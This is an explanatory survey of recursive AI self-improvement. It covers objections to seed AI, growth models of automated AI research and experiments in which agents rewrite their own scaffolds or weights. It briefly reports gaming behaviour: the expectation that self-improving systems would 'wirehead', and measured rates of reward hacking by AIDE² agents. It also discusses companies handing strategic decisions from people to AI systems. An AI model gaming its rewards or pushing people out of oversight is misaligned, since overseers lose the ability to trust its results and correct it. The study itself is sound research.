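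The idea of a seed AI also came with expectations about how people would build it. *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder, because nobody designed them for it. The leading AI systems today are neural networks, and they are useful for building their successors mainly because they learned to program and do research. Companies can therefore get a long way towards self-improving AI without setting out to build a seed, though this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

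Yampolskiy says nobody knows how capable a seed would have to be. He guesses that it would need roughly human intelligence, though he doesn't rule out less. The answer matters a lot to whether a self-improving AI could build the first AGI, because a seed can do so only if it is excellent at AI research while still poor at fields such as law or history.

### Yampolskiy's list of objections

Yampolskiy surveyed many reasons why recursive self-improvement might stop or never start. Some of them apply equally to a human team, so they do not favour either route. Physics limits how fast any computer can calculate, some problems have no solution, and others, such as the game of checkers, already have a perfect solution. Yampolskiy also thinks we are probably very far from reaching these limits.

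Another objection is that an AI system may be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Its complexity could even grow faster than its intelligence. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, since the system would be trying to lift itself by its own bootstraps. But the system could presumably improve its successors by experimenting, as people do, without understanding itself.

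Another problem comes from Löb's theorem in logic, which implies that a sufficiently powerful mathematical system can't prove its own reliability without contradicting itself. An AI system that refused to build a successor until it had proved that the successor would reason correctly might wait forever. AI developers instead rely on tests, which are less certain but allow the work to continue.

Yampolskiy also reports a result by Mahoney about how much a self-improving program can learn without information from outside. If each version of a program writes a better one, anyone who has the first version can recreate version 1,000,000 by running the process and stopping at that number, which takes only 20 bits to write down. So version 1,000,000 can contain only about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a fixed allowance for the instructions. This would severely limit a program that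 only rewrote itself, but would not apply in the same way to an AI system that could run experiments and collect new data.

Other objections concern the system's goals. Yampolskiy expects that self-improving machines above a certain level would choose to "wirehead", or give themselves their reward directly instead of earning it. This seems to favour a team of people working with AI tools, because people judging the work from outside could notice that scores were rising while the research was not improving.

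Yampolskiy mentions the bootstrap fallacy, too, but it adds little as an objection, for the reasons that Hall gave.

### Removing people one step at a time

A company might also end up with recursive self-improvement by handing over one task after another. In a scenario described by a participant in the forum discussion *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, human developers and AI models first improve the whole system together. The models then take on more of the work of finding ideas, streamlining the process and improving the architecture, until an AI agent understands enough of the process to do all of it.

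The discussion also includes reasons AI development might be automated before other jobs. AI developers know their own field best, and they accept the risk that their skills will become unnecessary. People in other fields might try to delay automation, and collecting data on their work could take a long time.

Companies also have an economic reason not to stop halfway, which strengthens the argument. Each step they hand from people to AI saves time, and competitors have to do the same or fall behind. Suppose a round of research takes 30 days, with 20 days of work by AI systems and 10 days of waiting for people to review it and decide what to do next. If better AI cuts its own part to 2 days, people account for 10 of the remaining 12. A company that then hands the reviews and decisions to AI could finish as many as six rounds in the time a more cautious competitor takes to finish one.

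Drexler agrees that competition can push people to hand over tactical decisions, where fast reactions are valuable. But he argues that strategic decisions are different, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. If managers spend a day deciding whether to start a three-month training run, removing the managers saves about 1% of the time, while a bad decision could waste all three months.

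So the pressure to automate is strongest for small, frequent decisions, and a company could automate nearly all of those while people still choose the direction. But this reply depends on people being good at judging AI advice. If AI systems consistently made better strategic choices than managers, competition would favour removing the managers even if it saved no time.

### Rival routes or stages of one

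Most of these arguments are compatible with a sequence in which human-machine teams come first and people do less of the work as AI improves. Even a seed AI would need people to build its first version. The main disagreement is about whether people will direct the work until AGI is built, or whether AI systems will take over earlier and finish it.

There may be no clear moment when one stage ends and the next begins. Yudkowsky made this point about machines that build copies of themselves. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, but still need one expensive computer chip from somewhere else, so a country would not achieve self-replication overnight. An AI company could similarly automate 99% of its research and still depend on people for a few important judgements.

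Developers can still choose now whether to train AI systems to develop ideas together with researchers or to complete whole projects alone. Weston and Foerster complain that existing attempts at automated AI scientists focus on producing things like papers faster, when the goal should be better research. The two kinds of training could produce quite different AI systems, even if the same company eventually uses both.

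The claims that people still disagree about are mostly these:

- AI systems can learn to direct AI research before they can do most other intellectual work. If they can't, people will direct the building of the first AGI.
- People improve the results even when their AI partner is very capable. Weston and Foerster's argument for "faster" depends on this, at least until AGI arrives.
- An AI company and its AI systems can produce most of the ideas they need. Hanson's view of how tools improve suggests that they would still depend on a much larger community.
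- Companies gain enough from handing over the last strategic decisions to make it worth the risk. Drexler thinks that they have little reason to do so, but that could change if AI systems develop better research taste than people have.

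## Models of when AI help becomes self-sustaining

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to building an AI system. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 10 of those are work that only people can do. If AI systems do the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, their part takes 1.8 hours and the whole project takes 11.8, so it runs about 8.5 times faster. Even if the AI systems worked instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so it can never run more than 10 times faster. In general, if people's tasks take a share p of the time and the rest runs k times faster,

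speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

which is always less than 1/p.

Amdahl's law describes a single project with a fixed division of labour between people and AI. If people must do 10 hours of a 100-hour project, AI can make it at most 10 times faster. But if the project builds a better AI system, that system may be able to do some of the work that only people could do before. If it takes over 5 of the 10 hours, the limit for an equally long project rises to 20 times. Whether the need for human work limits progress permanently therefore depends on how much of that work each new system takes over.

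### The basic growth model

Most recent models of this process adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They follow a quantity A, the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the compute needed to get a given result, so that A doubles when half as much compute is enough. In the basic model,

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the rate each time its quality doubles.

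With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β. In the long run, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the number of automated researchers more than doubles software quality, which more than doubles the number of researchers again.

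If β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, then at r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. At r = 0.7, each takes about 23% more time, and the next three take 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months. The percentages depend on β as well as r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives 35% more time at r = 0.7 because they set λ to 1, so ideas get harder to find more quickly.

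At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to just under four years, so the formula implies that A becomes infinite within that time. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If AI systems took over all the research when software quality was doubling every month, the following doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, according to Forethought's figures for r = 0.7. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

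### Estimates of r

Since r is the ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from historical data. Forethought does this for algorithms in general. In the median case, they became about 28% more efficient a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and the estimate for computer chess is 0.8.

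Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a range of roughly 1 to 4, because efficiency measures miss new abilities and because better training combines with other improvements, such as better scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory). They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their compute for experiments was growing. The adjustments are rough guesses, and the final range allows either outcome.

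Chan and colleagues use estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. In Ord's version of the model, λ can't exceed 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ = 1 and the same r, progress would still accelerate, but more gradually. Each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about two years.

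The data have bigger problems. The estimates use the number of published authors as the number of researchers, which could be too high or too low. As with Eth and Davidson's figures, some of the progress may have come from growing compute, in which case the true r would be lower. Chan and colleagues also argue that r could be higher, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Making AI researchers smarter could therefore help more than adding more of them.

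### When people are still on the team

The condition r > 1 applies when AI systems do everything. To include people, let

R = H^(1−s) · A^s

where H is a fixed human team and s is the AI systems' share of research effort. If they get 10% more done, total effort rises by about s times 10%. Putting this into the growth model changes the condition to s · r > 1. At r = 1.2, acceleration therefore requires s to be above about 0.83.

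Here, s is AI's share of the research effort, not the share of code that AI writes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) interpret s using the standard economic result that if a company spends its research money efficiently, each input's share of the spending equals its share of the effort. At s = 0.83, such a company would spend five-sixths of its research budget on running AI researchers. They found no public data on what companies actually spend on this.

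The table shows what happens for different values of s when r = 1.2 and β = 1. The last column is for a human team that grows instead of staying fixed.

| AI share of effort (s) | s · r | Each doubling, with a fixed human team | Long-run growth in software quality if the human team grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Takes twice as long as the last | 12% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Takes 32% longer | 15% a year |
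| 0.8 | 0.96 | Takes 3% longer | 60% a year |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | Takes 5% less time | Keeps accelerating |
| 1 | 1.2 | Takes 13% less time | Keeps accelerating, without people |

So acceleration could become self-sustaining before or after people leave the research team. At s = 0.9, people add little labour, since doubling their number would raise research effort by only 7%, but they could still be choosing every goal. A company could also hand everything over to AI systems and then find that r is below 1 and progress slows down.

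AI help can also add a lot of growth below the threshold. At s = 0.8, the loop can't sustain itself, but it eventually produces five times as much growth as the same human team would achieve alone.

### Tasks that only people can do

The formula for mixed teams is optimistic about AI, because it lets enough AI labour make up for any shortage of people. The basic model goes further and treats all research labour as interchangeable, an assumption that Tadepalli (2026) criticises in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

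Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI systems can do a share α (alpha) of them and people have to do the rest. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort then can't exceed

H / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, describes how easily one task can stand in for another. If they can't substitute for each other at all, σ is 0. When AI systems can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is then 10 times what the people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. That is a lot of room, but if the remaining 10% never shrinks, progress must eventually slow down, however many AI researchers the company runs.

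Sustained acceleration therefore depends on how fast AI systems become cheaper to run, which lets the company run more of them, and how fast they take over the remaining human tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both must be above 1. His estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%.

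The estimate for taking over tasks is probably the less reliable of the two. It relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. This works if the tasks left to people are mainly long ones. If people are still doing them because they require research taste, the trend in task length may be of little use in predicting when AI will take them over.

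In this model, AI systems never do every task, however advanced they become. An intelligence explosion is still possible because the share of tasks done by humans can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

### Limits on experiments and training time

A shortage of compute for experiments can hold research back just as a shortage of people can. Suppose AI systems do all the labour, but labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort. If the amount of experimentation is fixed, this is the same as s = 0.5 in the formula for mixed teams, so research accelerates only if r is above 2. Most of the central estimates of r are lower.

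But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much compute as before, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and the condition goes back to r > 1. This depends on whether the tests can stay small. If a test is informative only when it uses at least 1% of the compute of a full training run, a company that trains its best model on the same chips every year can run no more tests than before, because efficiency gains make both the tests and the final model more powerful without reducing the compute they use.

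According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so a sudden abundance of AI researchers would not speed up progress enormously.

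Training takes time as well. Ord shows that capabilities can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. If every new system takes at least three months to build, there are at most four a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for example if successive systems were two, four and then eight times as good as their predecessors.

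Developers could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and developers use a factor of three to shorten each run and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Ord expects the fastest growth to end once developers can't shorten the cycle any further. This may not matter much for the route to AGI, since reaching AGI requires only a finite improvement.

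### A threshold for present systems

Cunningham and colleagues try to find out whether the loop is already self-sustaining, which they define as AI being enough to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three numbers, and the result has to be greater than 1:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so it is 1.
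2. **How much better software raises capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making software about 2.7 times more efficient raises a system's score by about 6.5 points.
3. **How much capability raises research effort.** Nobody has measured this well, so they work out how large it would have to be.

For the loop to be self-sustaining, each point gained on the index must increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times faster with Claude. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop was apparently not self-sustaining over this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high,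 which would put the true gain even further below the threshold.

However, the result is sensitive to the first number. They also list an estimate that software efficiency, counted across all of AI development, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

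Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to AGI. AI systems could keep getting better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The loop might also produce only a spurt of progress. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double that efficiency. Further progress then depends on other parts of the system, where AI may be less helpful.

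### Cotra's calculation

Another way to study the loop is to start from the pace of progress and work backwards to how much AI must be helping. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, did this in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company was going about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift this requires, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it:

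1. **Software has to speed up more than progress as a whole.** Cotra treats capability as the product of software improvements and training compute, so their growth rates add up. She assumes that AI hasn't sped up the growth of training compute. If software used to provide half of the growth, it now has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, and if it provided two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
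2. **Researchers have to speed up more than software.** They also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and this compute are about equally important and that AI increases only the labour. The uplift then has to be the square of the software speed-up, or between 4 and 9.
3. **The uplift has to grow to keep progress at the new pace.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce and compute keep growing at about their old rates. After several months of this, Cotra thinks that the uplift needs to be about 10.

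She calls the result very uncertain, and the second step shows why. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift has to be about 6 if labour counts for half of research effort, 4 if it counts for two-thirds, and almost 16 if it counts for one-third.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. This offers some support, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues suspect this happened with a reported fourfold uplift.

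A tenfold uplift would be more useful than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work. Cotra compares this uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster, and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive.

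But a tenfold uplift doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. With Cotra's equal weights, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the research effort. That is about 7% per point over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, less than half of the 15% threshold. The newest models presumably score higher on the index, which would lower the average further.

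The average may be misleading, though, because most of the uplift seems to have come from recent models. If the whole increase in research effort came with the last seven points, it would be about 16% per point, just over the threshold. Lifland and colleagues argue that uplift must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each point. The most important question is therefore how much the latest models add, and the public data are too rough to answer it.

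### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

In this formula, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the formula's value is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones in later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, their effects die away.

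In the simplest version of the model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this number. A company can therefore progress very quickly while its loop is below the threshold. A loop slightly above the threshold can also look like ordinary progress at first, so fast improvement on benchmarks is weak evidence about whether a loop is above the threshold.

A loop that includes people can have a high reproduction number. If they check AI-generated research efficiently, most of its benefit reaches the next system. A laboratory without people could have a lower one if much of its AI systems' work was wrong.

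The length of each round limits how fast gains can build up. If each round multiplies a small advantage by about 1.5, and a better system takes six months to affect later research, the advantage takes about ten months to double, even with unlimited research capacity.

Burtsev runs several scenarios in which AGI would take 24 years without AI feedback. In one with fairly weak feedback, progress amplifies itself while the reproduction number is a little above 1, but the number drops below 1 again well before AGI because the easy discoveries run out. The self-amplification still helps a lot, and AGI arrives after about 13 years. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence follows less than half a year later. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

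The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, so their gains keep growing, though neither company's gains would do so alone. This fits Hanson's view that tools improve through a large community. A company that keeps all its discoveries secret might lose some of this effect.

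### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI systems help build their successors, but friction in the process offsets enough of the gain to prevent runaway progress.

The growth models partly support this objection, depending on what is lost. Wasting a constant fraction of AI researchers' output delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If half of their output is always useless, the effect in the basic model is the same as having half as many of them. At r = 1.2 and β = 1, the first doubling then takes about 14 months instead of 6, but each doubling still takes 13% less time than the last.

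The effect is different if the waste grows with the number of AI researchers. For example, a thousand agents might find a hundred useful ideas, while two thousand might find mostly the same ones. This duplication lowers λ, and therefore r, and could bring r below 1.

Part of each improvement can also be lost before it speeds up work on the next system. A new model might be 20% better at research tasks but raise the laboratory's research effort by only 10%, because people take just as long to review its work or experiments have to wait for chips. This has the same effect as lowering s in the formula for mixed teams. At r = 1.2, losing more than about a sixth of each improvement would stop the acceleration. At r = 1.9, the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the loop could lose almost half and still accelerate.

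Lambert could easily be right if r is near the lower end of the estimates, since losing a sixth of each improvement doesn't seem like much in a large organisation. AI systems would then keep multiplying the work of a human team, perhaps several times over, but progress would still depend on adding people and compute.

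## Experiments with systems that rewrite themselves

Researchers have built small, working versions of the loop that the growth models describe, in which AI systems rewrite other AI systems or themselves. These experiments can produce three results that are easy to confuse:

- The system improves a product, such as a program that someone asked it to speed up.
- The system improves itself, so its next version is better at its job.
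- The improved system is also better at improving, so it finds gains that the old version would have missed or found more slowly.

Self-improvement can compound only if it makes a system better at making improvements, which self-compiling compilers don't do. Researchers can test for this by giving the old and new versions the same thing to improve and the same number of attempts, but few experiments include this test.

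### From proof to trial and error

EURISKO stalled even with a person removing its bad rules. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed a much stricter theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will do more good than leaving its code unchanged.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on the model and the task, and the only realistic way to find out is to try it.

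Recent systems try changes and keep the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with problems that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the best correct versions go into a database as starting points for further changes.

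AlphaEvolve has found better ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For instance, its method for multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 one takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. Genewein and colleagues also credit it with better circuits for production chips. These improvements could make later AI systems cheaper to build, but a run does not change AlphaEvolve itself.

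Getting a useful result can also take a lot of human work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between their starting design and the best possible one. But the researchers had to set up the problem, run a small trial, work out why results on new data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and run it again on a larger scale.

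### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own scaffold. It starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, usually one with a high score. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

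Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Later agents could edit part of a file without replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. The archive helped because a change that lowers the score can lead to a higher one later. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

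The improvements also worked with a different model. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then switched both the first agent and the best one to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent solved 19% of the problems and the best one solved 59.5%.

In another version of the experiment, the original agent did all the rewriting. It found improvements early on but soon slowed down, while the full system kept finding them. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, at least when the task was to write code that makes an agent better at writing code.

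People still chose the tests and the rules for picking agents, and the underlying model never changed. An agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because it would take a lot of compute. Even without this step, one run took about two weeks.

The agent with the highest score also isn't always the best one to do the next rewrite, since an agent with a mediocre score might produce excellent successors. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates agents by how their whole line of descendants performs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

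### Rewriting the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a human-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change, and its agents couldn't alter that procedure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it editable too. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that can rewrite both parts.

The researchers first let hyperagents develop on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. The hyperagents invented ways to help themselves improve, such as keeping a record of scores across versions and notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that the latest version had started predicting acceptance for 94% of papers after an earlier correction went too far.

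The next experiment directly tested whether the systems had become better at improving. The researchers froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent for a new job, grading solutions to maths olympiad problems. The best agents it produced typically agreed with expert graders 63% of the time, compared with 0% for those from the original rewriting part, which had the same number of attempts. Moving only the rewriting part to the new job gave 62%, while moving only the part that does the task gave 10%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting part. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two jobs also got 0%, so whatever they had learned about improving did not carry over.

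This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can get better at improving, but the starting agents' scores of zero exaggerate the difference. Those agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the correct format.

The advantage also mostly disappeared over time. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves on the grading job, experienced hyperagents reached 64% and fresh ones 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience helped the hyperagents improve faster at first, but there was no clear sign that it raised the score they could eventually reach. *Hyperagents* concludes that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

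### AIDE², step by step

AIDE² is especially relevant to AI development because the agent it rewrites does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how the company Weco AI built and tested it. The loop has four steps:

1. A research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model to reach a target, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It edits code, sees a public score and hands in the solution it thinks is best.
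2. The researchers' software scores these solutions on hidden data and averages the results into a grade for the agent.
3. A second research agent, the rewriter, looks at the earlier agents and their grades and changes the code of the best one so far.
4. The new agent does the same tasks on the same budget. If it gets a higher grade than the best one so far, the next rewrite starts from it.

Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't get a better grade by spending more. The first agent was a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent. For comparison, the researchers used the agent that Weco's staff had developed for customers over two years.

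In eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. The accepted rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements came less often after the first two. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

Some of the changes sound like ones a good engineer would make. The first agent kept refining whichever solution had the highest score. The final one switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history that the first agent read, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the tests. Other changes were useless. One new rule, meant to stop the agent from picking a solution with a lucky score, never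 changed which solution it picked.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the loop, although an intermediate version beat the final agent on two of them. To test for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure, the researchers had the agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips, then checked whether the speed-ups persisted in real training runs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the human-built one.

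These results are impressive, but AIDE² mostly wasn't rewriting itself. The human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites in the main run, so none of the accepted improvements made the rewriter better. One research agent was improving another, which is closer to improving a product than the paper's title suggests.

The researchers then tested the improved agent as the rewriter, in what they call the ignition test. The agent from rewrite 47 and the human-built agent each tried to improve a copy of the human-built agent, in three runs of 50 rewrites. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent as rewriter and 0.782 with the human-built one. Runs with the improved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 rewrites, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Both averages are close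 to the 0.778 that the main run reached, which may mean that this set-up levels off at about 0.78 whichever agent does the rewriting.

### Models that edit their own weights

The self-improving agents above all left their underlying models unchanged. In November 2026, two groups let a model edit its own weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, without any of the usual training.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights a programming session in which it could read and change those weights. The model could also see its graded answers to practice maths problems and run itself up to 20 times. Many of its answers failed because it never finished them. On one problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The model worked out possible edits to its weights and tested them.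 Before it submitted an edit, the researchers' software checked the edit on problems the model couldn't see.

The best edit just added 0.5 to one setting in 48 of the model's layers. With this edit, the model finished more of its answers, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family couldn't improve themselves this way. The smallest made no edit, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

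In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model did improve itself, but none of its eight consecutive sessions built on the one before, because each began with the original weights. In five sessions the model withdrew or had no edit to submit, and the edits from the other three gave accuracies of 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, and Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, describes this as eight rounds of continuous improvement. But the three edits were separate attempts to improve the same model, and three attempts of different quality have a one in six chance of coming in rising order.

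Zhang and Li (2026) did carry the gains forward in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In their system, SelfWrite, another 27-billion-weight model writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. Software tests each edit on 500 hidden maths problems and merges the best into the model, which then writes the next eight. The score on these problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points over the first four generations and did not change in the fifth.

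These gains look better than they are because each is the best of eight, and the luckiest edit would usually score a little higher even if none made any real difference. On 500 other problems that played no part in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.75%. SelfWrite's gain of 1.45 points could be mostly luck, since the margin of error was roughly 1.5 points in Fan and colleagues' tests, which used about as many problems and twice as many answers to each. Zhang and Li also don't report results with the original model writing all the edits, which would have shown whether the edited models were better editors.

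The systems differ a lot in whether an improved version does the next round of work:

| System | What it can change | What writes the next change | Evidence that it got better at improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program people give it | The same system as before | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | An improved agent | Kept gaining after a fixed rewriter had slowed |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including its method of rewriting | An improved agent | Much faster start on a new job, no clear lead later |
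| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | The human-built agent, except in the ignition test | Inconclusive |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Its weights | The original model | None |
| SelfWrite | Its weights | The edited model | No comparison with the original model |

### The cost of checking

Testing whether a change helps usually takes far more computation than writing it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this for agents that try to improve while they work through a series of programming and command-line tasks. Three of the methods they studied write new skills or scaffold code and test them on earlier tasks. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) that these methods used for self-improvement. In one series, one of these methods, EvoSkill, used 497 million tokens to re-test skills it already had and 182 million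 on the tasks themselves.

Much of this effort was also wasted. Another method, Meta-Harness, put 53% of the tokens it used for improvement into versions that it never used on a later task.

The researchers compared these methods with a simple alternative. After every four tasks, a model looks at the failures and revises one short note, which the agent reads before each new task. No step tests whether the note helps. This agent was at least as accurate as the three elaborate ones in every setting, and used about 66% to 71% fewer tokens.

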